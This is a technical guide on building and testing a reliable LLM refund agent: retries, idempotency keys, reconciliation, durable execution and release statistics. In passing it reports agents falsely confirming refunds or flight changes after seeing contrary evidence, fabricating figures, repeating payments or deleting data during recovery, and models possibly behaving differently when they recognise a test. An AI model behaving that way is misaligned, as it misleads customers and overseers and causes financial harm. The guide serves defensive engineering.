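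In tests on programming problems, cut-off replies did the most harm. Programs usually detect a server error and retry, but they can treat a cut-off reply as complete and send it to the next stage. MapCoder passes work through a fixed sequence of stages, and faults lowered its solve rate by 46 to 49 percentage points with each of the four models tested.

In the project's own figures, the ranking of agent designs by robustness differs between models. MapCoder always came last, but a system called EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models. The project nonetheless reports that the ranking was identical for all four models, and concludes that an agent's design determines its robustness.

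The simple runtime for the refund agent is vulnerable to the same fault, because it ends the run when a reply contains no tool call, even if the reply is empty or was cut off before the call. It would then record a finished run although the customer had received nothing. To prevent this, the runtime should accept a reply as final only if the reply has text and a normal finish reason, and otherwise repeat the model call, up to a limit.

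### When does a warning help?

Telling agents to check their results did not help in Kraishan's test of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. When a line in the prompt asked for a brief check after every tool call, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan contrasts this with *Tools Fail* (2024), in which a short warning helped models catch the errors of a deliberately faulty calculator.

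A warning also helped in ToolMaze. The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with it.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | 49.0% → 75.5% | 59.8% → 65.3% |
| Permanent error | 27.0% → 39.5% | 30.0% → 42.5% |
| Corrupted result, once | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.8% → 43.3% |
| Corrupted result, every time | 6.0% → 25.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |

Kraishan suggests that the difference came from the task. The models with the calculator judged a single result on request, while Kraishan's agents had to notice an error during a longer job. But the ToolMaze agents were also in the middle of a job, so this can't be the whole explanation.

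The wording differed too. Kraishan asked the agent for a check but didn't tell it what to do if the check failed. The ToolMaze prompt warned that tools might return unexpected data and told the agent to look for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types. It added that other combinations of tools might work, and that the agent should stop and report the problem if none did. Kraishan's standard prompt already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so an extra line may have had less to improve.

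Some errors are easier to see than others. ToolMaze's corrupted results contain contradictions or impossible values, such as a negative number of items in stock, whereas a price that is 30% too high may look normal. In Dip and colleagues' database test, where the error was invisible, adding a checklist to the prompt reduced the share of wrong answers only from 74.0% to 72.3%.

A warning like the one in ToolMaze is therefore worth adding, but the shop should also test it with working tools. Zhu and colleagues tested the warning only on tasks with faults, so their results don't show how often it makes an agent abandon a task for no reason.

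### Matching the remedy to the fault

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) describe a runtime that identifies the type of fault, chooses a remedy and checks the outcome. In their main experiment, it completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for plain retries. That experiment was a simulation without a live model, and they wrote the tools, faults and remedies themselves. When they added a live model, the runtime completed every task, but so did plain retries and complete replanning. The approach is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it beats retrying.

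Other studies measured individual remedies more convincingly. For the refund agent, they suggest the following plan:

| Fault | First remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` times out | Retry once or twice after a pause | Use another source, or hand over |
| A tool is missing or denies access | Use another tool | Hand over |
| A field is missing or has the wrong type | Reject the result and request it again | Use another source, or hand over |
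| A value is plausible but wrong | Compare it with a second source | Withhold it and hand over |
| The model's reply is empty or cut off | Repeat the model call | Hand over |

**Retries** work for temporary errors. With the warning in the prompt, the models tested in ToolMaze recovered from 81% of temporary errors on average, but from only 38% of permanent ones. An agent can safely retry `get_order`, which only reads data, but retrying `issue_refund` could issue a second refund if the first call went through.

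**Fallback tools** help when the agent knows about them. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns simple rules from successful runs, for example that a price is always positive. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a warning and a list of tools that could do the same job. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with corrupted results, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%, even though the prompt already told the agents to watch for faults. In a separate test, a warning alone did no better than no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. The refund agent has only one order database, but the shop could also let it look up the price in the payment service's record of the original charge.

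**Schema checks** compare data with a description of the expected fields and types, and are useful for requests as well as results. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research databases silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, such as a misnamed filter. In one case, the count was 691 times too high. They then gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine of these databases. Rejecting any request with an undocumented parameter reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%.

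A schema check won't catch a $60 price for a $40 kettle, because $60 is a valid price. Learned rules miss some errors too. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their learned rules on faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. Their program caught 83% of the errors that broke a rule about structured values, but only 22% of the errors inside plausible text.

**A second source** can expose such errors, and sometimes a second question to the same source is enough. Suppose the agent asks how many refunds a customer has had this year, and the database ignores the customer's name and returns all 9,000 refunds. The runtime can also ask for the number of refunds to everyone *except* this customer. The two answers should add up to the total:

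*refunds to this customer + refunds to all others = all refunds*

If the database ignores the name in both queries, the left side comes to 18,000 and the right side to 9,000, so the first answer can't be trusted. Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on this kind of check, using the seven open-weight models.

| Runtime's response to a failed check | Wrong answers | Range across models |
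|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warns the agent and lets it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–4% |

In an earlier version of the experiment, agents reported the suspect number in 64% of the runs where they received a warning, and many mentioned the warning when they did. The runtime should therefore withhold a value that has failed a reliable check, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Withholding did not reduce the share of correct answers on tasks without faults.

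Kaynar and colleagues tested a check on the final answer. A stronger model supervised the agent, and ordinary code checked whether each figure in the answer appeared in a tool's output or followed from it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. For the refund agent, such a check would catch an invented price but not a wrong price from the database, because the wrong price would appear in a tool's output.

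**Handing over to a person** is necessary because an agent that withholds a value avoids a wrong answer but doesn't complete the task. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the agents mostly ended with "cannot be determined". For the shop, whether to hand over depends on how often the check is right. If an employee costs $3 per case and a wrong price causes an average overpayment of $20, handing over saves money when more than 15% of the flagged records are wrong.

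## What happens when an agent is stopped in the middle of an action?

Suppose the refund agent has reached step 3 of the kettle case. The runtime sends the $40 refund request and the payment service pays, but the reply never arrives. While the runtime waits, the run reaches its time limit and ends. The history now contains the refund request but no result.

It would look exactly the same if the request had never reached the payment service, or if the service were still working on it. Whoever picks up the case has three simple choices, and all of them can go wrong:

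- **Send the request again.** If the first one went through, the customer gets $80.
- **Assume it worked.** If the first request never arrived, the customer gets an email about a refund that doesn't exist.
- **Stop.** Nobody pays twice, but nobody knows whether the customer has the money.

Agents often do damage when they have to recover from an interrupted action themselves. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed partway through a series of changes to simulated apps. In 143 cases, they could confirm that some changes had taken effect and judge what the agent did next. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. The agent repeated an action in 20 of the 30, and in the others it deleted data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Few of the runs used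 models from 2026, so current agents may do better.

### A record before the action

The log entry that the runtime saves before moving money also shows which actions need checking after a crash. For the refund, this record works as follows:

```
save record: refund, order 4471, item 1, $40, key, "started"
wait until storage confirms the record
reply = payment service(order 4471, $40, key)
save the refund number and change the record to "completed"
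```

The second line makes the runtime wait until storage has finished writing before it sends the request. Otherwise, a crash could leave a payment without a record.

If a payment is marked `completed` after a restart, the runtime must not pay again. A payment marked `started` may or may not have gone through, because the runtime could have crashed before sending the request or after the money moved.

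### A key that makes repetition safe

The record also contains an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns that response to any repeat, without making a second payment. If the repeat has a different amount, Stripe returns an error.

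Idempotency keys expire, though. Version 1 of Stripe's interface keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then treat a repeat as a new request. If a refund waits all weekend for someone to investigate, its key may no longer prevent a duplicate. According to *Idempotency*, a guide from the payment provider Checkout.com, its keys last 24 hours in production but 120 seconds in the test environment. An engineer who restarts the agent there after five minutes could see a double refund that wouldn't happen in production.

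Every attempt must carry the same key, and models don't always keep track of keys, so the runtime should create it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests in which recent models used simulated services that sometimes failed. In 432 retries, the agent reused the original key while the first request was still in progress, and none caused a duplicate. In two others, it made up a new key, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

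The wording around a key can also mislead a model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna both the right key for a retry and a wrong one. Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the wrong one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

A runtime can compute the key from the request itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key built from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time window. However, a retry in the next window would get a new key, and two legitimate requests can have the same contents. If order 4471 had contained two cracked kettles, the shop would owe two identical $40 refunds.

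Trofimov and Novikov estimated that keys based on contents alone would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but that in 30 runs they would also have matched actions the task required. The shop could instead build its key from the order and item numbers, such as `refund-4471-1`. This key stays the same if the model rewrites its request, and the second kettle gets a different key.

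### Checking whether the refund went through

A key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't always show whether the first one happened. If Stripe has an internal error while processing a refund, version 1 saves the error and returns it to every repeat with the same key, even if the money has moved. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the refund. Checking the outside system in this way is called reconciliation, and it is easier if the shop has put its own case number in the refund's data fields, as Stripe recommends.

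If a request gets no reply, Stripe recommends retrying it with the same key, but only within the first 24 hours. After that, it advises developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one until they know what happened, and to contact support if they can't find out.

An agent can also check too early whether an action went through. When a service had completed the action and only the reply was missing, the leading models in Li's tests created a duplicate 0.5% of the time, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they created duplicates in 56% of runs, because the agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through.

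Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose that whenever a request gets lost, the agent completes the refund within *T* minutes. It must therefore send a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request isn't lost but takes longer than *T*. Until it completes, every lookup gives the same result as if it were lost. The agent therefore sends the second request, and the customer gets paid twice.

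Waiting before the lookup works only if the service has a known maximum processing time. When delayed requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes brought the share of runs with no missing or duplicate actions to 99%. When they took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait brought that share to only 84%.

Keys worked better. When Li changed the services to accept a key for every action that needed one, the agents used keys almost every time, and the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Keys also help when the network delivers one request twice. The agent gets no error in that case, so it has no reason to check.

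### Reversing an action

If the lookup shows that $80 went out, the shop can try a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one. In the *saga pattern*, developers pair each step of a long process with an action that undoes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance by whether they can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't be compensated at all.

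The extra refund is only partly reversible, because the shop can ask for the $40 back but the customer may not pay. The shop also can't unsend an email and can only send a correction. The agent should therefore send its confirmation after the runtime has verified that the refund went through.

In most experiments in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which describes an extension for LangGraph, a language model chooses the compensating action. For an agent with four tools, a list written by the engineers would be safer. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before the run.

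Few systems offer any kind of reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and some of these restore only the agent's own memory.

### The refund at each crash point

With a record, a key and a lookup, the runtime can recover wherever the run stops:

| Where the run stops | Record | Money | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
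| Before the runtime saves the record | None | Not sent | Perform the step normally |
| After the record, before the request | `started` | Not sent | Lookup finds nothing, so resend with the same key |
| While the payment service is working | `started` | In progress | Lookup may find nothing, so resend with the same key |
| After the payment, before the reply | `started` | $40 paid | Lookup finds the refund, so mark it `completed` |
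| After the reply, before the runtime saves it | `started` | $40 paid | Lookup finds the refund, so mark it `completed` |
| After the runtime saves the result | `completed` | $40 paid | Continue with the email |

The record is the same in the four middle rows. A lookup may not show whether a request was never sent or is still in progress, but with a key the runtime can resend it in either case.

### Xu's fault experiments

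Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a runtime with these safeguards and tested it with ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after the outside change, missing replies, repeated requests and failures to save records. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate log in the target system counted the changes that actually occurred.

On each platform, the full design repeated no changes in 200 comparisons involving a crash or a repeated request. Each of three simpler designs, which had no keys or action records, repeated changes in 117 of the 200.

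Xu then removed parts of the full design. Removing reconciliation caused no duplicates, but the runtime couldn't determine the outcome of any of the 100 crashes that followed a change, while the full design resolved all 100. Removing the action record and related functions also caused no duplicates, but the runtime recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full design. For the shop, the key would prevent the second $40, but an employee would still have to find out whether the first went through.

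A follow-up with missing or delayed replies showed another way to prevent repeats. The simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket update, but they never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target rejected the second request. It accepted a status change only if the case still had the expected status. The shop could apply the same rule to its database by letting an order move to "refunded" only from "paid".

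The safeguards slowed the runtime to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest design, from 319 to 42 actions per second on Linux and from 21 to 3 on Windows. That would hardly affect the refund agent, since even three actions per second is about 260,000 a day, but it would noticeably slow a system that makes many small, fast changes.

The more serious drawback is that actions can remain unfinished. The full design does not mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu prevented the evidence from being saved, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended unresolved. Before release, the shop should decide how to handle such cases. It could hold back the email and refer the case to an employee, or let the run continue based on the payment service's confirmation.

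Xu tested one runtime against a target built for the study, and every trial reused one of 96 recorded model responses. The results show what the safeguards do with a fixed request, but not what a live model would do after an interruption, how a real payment provider would behave, or how often such faults occur.

### Services without keys or status checks

The right response to a missing reply depends on what the service supports:

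| Service supports | What the runtime should do |
|---|---|
| Keys | Resend with the same key before it expires |
| Changes only from an expected earlier status | Resend, since the service rejects a second change |
| Lookups only | Wait, look up the action and resend only if it is absent |
| None of these | Don't resend automatically |

With lookups alone, a small risk of duplicates remains, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* acknowledges.

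If the service offers nothing, someone has to decide which mistake would do less harm. A second confirmation email does little harm, so the shop may choose to resend it. For the refund, let *p* be the chance that the first request went through. Resending costs the shop *p* × $40 on average, and having an employee investigate costs $3. Resending is cheaper only if *p* is below 7.5%, and after a timeout *p* is probably much higher. The employee can call the payment provider, wait for the bank statement or ask the customer.

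When the leading models in Li's tests couldn't check a service, they asked a human operator for help 87% of the time and caused duplicates in 13% of runs. They caused duplicates more often, in 28% to 31% of runs, when services offered lookups but no keys, because they trusted lookups made too early. However, the simulated operator always knew what had happened, and a real employee might not.

Developers should also check whether the client library that connects to the service retries automatically. Many libraries resend a request after a timeout without informing the model. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs with no missing or duplicate actions from 72% to 50%.

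### What durable-execution tools guarantee

Durable-execution tools save the result of each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash without running those steps again. For an agent, the saved results should include the model's replies. Otherwise, the model may choose a different payment amount after the restart, and the payment service will reject the request because its key was already used with the original amount.

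Temporal is a widely used tool that saves a program's completed steps. Temporal's *Durable AI* lists integrations with several agent frameworks, including Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and Google's ADK. However, a step can still run more than once. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a program that completes a step and crashes just before reporting it. Temporal then runs the step again, so a payment without an idempotency key could go out twice.

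AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two settings for handling interrupted steps. By default, AWS runs an interrupted step again. Under the stricter setting, AWS records the start of each step before running it, and reports an interrupted step instead of repeating it. This setting applies to each attempt, so for payments AWS advises developers to turn off retries as well. The step then runs at most once, so the payment may not have happened.

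LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that LangGraph resumes from the start of the interrupted stage, not from the line where it stopped. LangGraph can save progress before each new round of work, during that round, or only when the run exits. With the last option, a crash loses the progress made during the run. The documentation for Google's ADK warns that tools may run more than once after a restart.

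| Tool | What it provides | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Records each step as completed once | Make steps safe to repeat |
| AWS | Repeats an interrupted step or reports it | Choose the setting, and disable retries for payments |
| LangChain's LangGraph | Resumes from the last saved state | Wrap outside actions in separate tasks and use keys |
| ADK | Restores the results of completed tools | Prevent duplicate purchases |

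Some frameworks don't work as documented. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks with scripted tasks and no model. In one test, Khan killed LangGraph 1.2.9 after it had saved a task's result, and the task ran again on restart. CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation.

Pausing for human approval carries a similar risk. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once, nearly all of them performed the approved action. If two of the shop's servers received an employee's approval, each could send the refund. An idempotency key would prevent the duplicate refund. For actions without keys, the servers could use a shared record that only one of them can claim.

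### Stopping and resuming safely

A runtime can avoid many of these situations by waiting for a safe point before it stops the agent. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to an open-source agent framework, offers three options: stop immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. The last option lets a tool call such as a payment finish. If the agent doesn't reach a safe point in time, the framework stops it anyway. LangGraph has had a similar function since version 1.2, which lets the current round of work finish and saves the state. Because this function never interrupts work in progress, LangChain advises combining it with a timeout.

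The runtime should also start an action only if enough time remains to finish it. Suppose the payment call may take 30 seconds and the lookup another 10. If only 20 seconds remain, the runtime should not start the refund. It can end the run with the case still unpaid, which is much easier to resume than a refund with an unknown outcome.

A power failure can still stop the run at any point, so the runtime needs a fixed procedure for resuming:

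1. Make sure that no other process is running the case.
2. Find every action whose record is still `started`.
3. Look up each one, and resend it only if the service's safeguards allow.
4. Add the results to the history, and hand the case to an employee if any outcome is still unknown.
5. Call the model again, with the steps and money already used still counting toward the limits.

The lookups come before the model call because a model that sees a refund request without a result may simply request the refund again.

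## How much does a passed failure test prove?

Suppose the shop's engineers make `issue_refund` pay the $40 for the kettle and then return a timeout. In all eight test runs, the refund agent checks whether the payment went through before retrying. An agent that checks only 95% of the time would also pass all eight runs about two times in three, since 0.95⁸ is 0.66. Eight passes therefore can't distinguish an agent that always checks from one that risks a double payment in about one timeout out of twenty.

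### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent fails with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. With more than about 30 runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*, the earlier rule of thumb.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
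|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The test plan for the refund agent runs each fault ten times. That is enough to catch an agent that usually mishandles a fault, but an agent that fails 26% of the time could still pass all ten runs.

In a fault test, a "use" is a case where the fault occurs. If the payment service times out on one refund in 1,000 and the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, the agent encounters about ten timeouts a month. It would make two or three double payments a month at a failure rate of 26%, and about one every ten months at 1%. So the shop can accept weaker evidence for rare faults if it knows how rare they are, though an outage can produce a year's worth of timeouts in an afternoon.

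For the worst failures, testing alone would take far too many runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with aircraft, for which the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Even bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 clean runs for each fault, or $9,000 at three cents a run, and the shop would have to repeat them after every change. A rule in the payment code that blocks a second refund for the same item is much cheaper, because it is ordinary code that a few tests can check.

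### Succeeding every time

τ-bench introduced a stricter measure than the average success rate. It is called pass^k, and it is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* recorded runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 18 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 5, this gives 8,568 / 15,504, or 55%. Calculating 0.9⁵ instead gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives too high a figure on average.

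A team should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another. Its average success rate is 75%, so averaging first gives a pass^4 of 0.75⁴, or 32%. The correct figure is 53%, the average of 100% for the first task and 6% for the second.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports results from models that each attempted 507 business tasks, including refunds, 20 times per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on almost none. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which a team can identify and pass to employees. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%, so it was unpredictable on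 most of them.

### One order tested 300 times

Three hundred runs without a failure on order 4471 put an upper limit on the failure rate for that order, but they are much weaker evidence about a customer with three items, a voucher and a partly delivered parcel. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards agency NIST, draws the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider range of similar questions.

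Milletarì and Kundu show how the uncertainty about new tasks depends on both the number of tasks, *M*, and the number of runs per task, *N*:

*variance of the average = (variation between tasks) / M + (variation between runs) / (M × N)*

More runs per task shrink only the second term. In a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, Milletarì and Kundu got an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while allowing for the small number of tasks gave 7.3. Even if the same 20 tasks had been repeated endlessly, the standard error would have stayed at about 7 points.

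The same problem appears in real experiments. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes tests with 15 tasks, each run five times. Intervals calculated as if every run were independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals calculated with the task as the unit.

If the shop can do 300 runs per fault, it will learn more about future customers from 300 different orders than from one order repeated 300 times. The engineers should also run a smaller set of orders repeatedly, because a single run can't show whether an order fails always or only occasionally. All the orders have to resemble real ones, since extra runs don't correct an unrepresentative selection.

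### Adding new wording and faults

A customer may describe the broken kettle vaguely on the same day that the order database is slow. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes measuring repetition, wording and faults together:

*R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k with wording changes of strength ε and tool faults of intensity λ*

At ε = 0.1, the test replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant details and corrections. At λ = 0.2, about 15% to 20% of tool calls fail. As in τ-bench, the agent may take any route to the right final state.

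Gupta tested 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two agent designs and two runs per setting. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far behind current ones. The stronger wording changes lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%.

The comparisons between faults are much weaker. Gupta names rate limits (refusals caused by too many requests) as the most damaging fault, but agents passed only two fewer runs with rate limits (75 of 80) than with a mixture of faults (77 of 80). Gupta also concludes that single-run success rates overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest drop in the results for the four fields is from 87.5% for one run to 75% for two, and the experiment included at most two runs per setting.

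The shop can still use the idea without relying on the numbers. It can run each fault with several versions of the customer's message, including some that are vague or in which the customer corrects an earlier statement, and check whether an agent that handles a timeout after a clear complaint also handles it after a confusing one.

### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

When an agent repeats an injected falsehood, it is ignoring contrary evidence only if it has already seen that evidence.

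*SSCBench* illustrates this with an airline customer who wants to change a reservation. The test blocks the change, but the tool still returns `status: success`. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation, which is unchanged. In another, it sees the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. Both runs fail, but only in the second did the agent disregard evidence, since in the first it hadn't checked the reservation before making the claim.

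The benchmark records when valid contrary evidence enters the agent's history and when the agent first uses the affected fact. It includes a case only if the agent could have found the evidence in time with its normal tools. The full experiment covered 1,191 runs with faults, across five models and four kinds of fault. In the main analysis of blocked changes, agents relied on a false success message in 101 of 141 runs.

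| When contrary evidence appeared | Runs that relied on the false message |
|---|---|
| Before the agent first used it | 17 |
| After the agent first used it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Of the 44 runs in which the agent eventually saw the evidence, only 17 support the claim that it ignored evidence it already had. At least 13 of those 17 came from one model, DeepSeek's Flash. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false message in all 30 of its runs, but the contrary evidence appeared in none of them, so its 100% failure rate doesn't show how it would treat such evidence.

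The two problems need different remedies. In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end, so a lookup before the first message might well have prevented the error. In 14 of the 17 early cases, it still endorsed the claim at the end, and another lookup would probably not have helped. In those cases, the runtime would have to withhold the message.

Small details of a tool can change how often an agent checks. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, runs that relied on the false message rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. The shop could add such a cue to the result of `issue_refund`, or have the runtime look up the refund itself.

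Automated analysis only partly identified when agents relied on a fault. Human reviewers labelled 120 faulty runs, and the best method that covered the full set was an adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures. It found 82% of the runs in which the agent relied on the fault, and 82% of its flags were correct. It named the exact step where the reliance began in only 51% of cases. Where contrary evidence never appeared, it found only 9% of the runs in which the agent relied on the fault. Engineers who inject a fault know the false value, so it would help to also search for the first tool call or email that contains it, though this would miss figures the agent calculated from that value.

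### Real customers and unplanned faults

Simulated customers are usually easier to serve than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing the customer in τ-bench's tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made some of the simulator's habits more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

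People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They judged that 71% of the conversations it failed were successful and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some customers may have believed a false confirmation because they can't see the database, but a correct database entry doesn't guarantee that the customer is satisfied.

*Lost in Simulation* found that changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. In its human study, people in the United States succeeded 39% of the time on tasks that the agent had completed in 60% of runs with a simulated user, and 31% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation. Part of the gap on the always-failed tasks may be luck, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each.

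The agent also served some groups worse. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A shop that tests with one polite simulator would not notice this gap, so it should have real customers try a sample of easy and hard cases, including some with faults.

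A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would with a real customer.

A test set includes only faults that someone thought of. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, notes that simulators and the programs that grade runs can share blind spots, and recommends confirming improvements with a small initial release. If the shop gave the new agent 3% of its 10,000 monthly refunds, it would have about 300 real cases after a month. That sample would reveal common faults that the tests missed, but could easily miss one that occurs once in 1,000 refunds.

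### A release rule for the refund agent

An average score can hide a dangerous failure. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends capping catastrophic events first and improving success, speed and cost within those caps. For the refund agent, the thresholds could be:

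| Severity | Examples | Requirement for each fault |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Pays twice, pays the wrong customer or reveals someone else's order | No failures, and ordinary code that blocks the action |
| Serious | Refunds the wrong amount or confirms a refund that didn't happen | At most one failure in 300 runs |
| Minor | Hands over a case it could have finished | At most 30 in 300 runs |

One serious failure in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the serious failure rate. Without the 10% limit on minor failures, an agent could meet the first two requirements by handing every case to an employee.

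The engineers would run 300 different orders, with varied customer messages, under each of the seven faults that use a live model and once without a fault. They would also repeat 20 of the orders four more times in each condition to look for inconsistent behaviour. The total is about 3,040 runs, or roughly $90 at three cents each, although runs with faults are often longer and may cost more. A program can count the payments in every run. It can also pick out emails that mention a refund when no payment went through, and a person can read these and a random sample of the rest.

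Song proposes fewer repetitions. Every case that tests a safety rule must pass three to five times in a row, and about 95% of the cases that test quality must do the same. Song doesn't test this requirement in an experiment. An agent that breaks a safety rule in 10% of runs would pass five repetitions of a single case 59% of the time, so the requirement gives good protection only with many different cases.

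Some results should block the release outright:

- **A critical failure in any run**, including a run without a fault. If the payment code stopped the payment in time, the agent still needs a fix.
- **A failed test of ordinary code**, such as a step limit that doesn't stop the stub. This code should work every time.
- **A critical check without a verdict.** Song counts such a check as failed.

A run in which the planned fault never occurred doesn't test how the agent handles that fault, so the engineers should replace it. After a blocked release, they should fix the cause, keep the failed case in the test set and repeat all 300 runs. If they just repeated the test until the agent passed, without fixing the cause, the pass would be weak evidence. An agent with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing 300 runs cleanly, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

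A person can review borderline results. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a release check with three outcomes: deploy, block, or manual review when the evidence is inconclusive or the tests cover too little. The shop might send a release with two or three serious failures in 300 to manual review and block one with four or more.

A pass applies only to the version that the engineers tested. The shop should record the model, prompt, tools, policy and runtime settings together and repeat the tests when any of them changes:

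| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, including a replacement forced by the provider | All |
| Prompt, tool description or refund policy | Critical tests after each edit, all before release |
| Database format or payment provider | All tests that use the affected tool, and all critical tests |
| Limits, retries or restart code | Stub tests, timeouts and interrupted payments |

These tests are still needed when a model's average success rate improves. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its average success rate rose by 14.5 points, but its observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of these declines may be due to chance, since each rate came from a limited number of runs.

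To compare two versions fairly, the engineers can run both on the same orders and look only at those where the results differ. If only the old version passes on *b* orders and only the new one on *c*, McNemar's test, which Song recommends, gives

*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)*

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 8, the value is 4.3, so the new version is probably worse.

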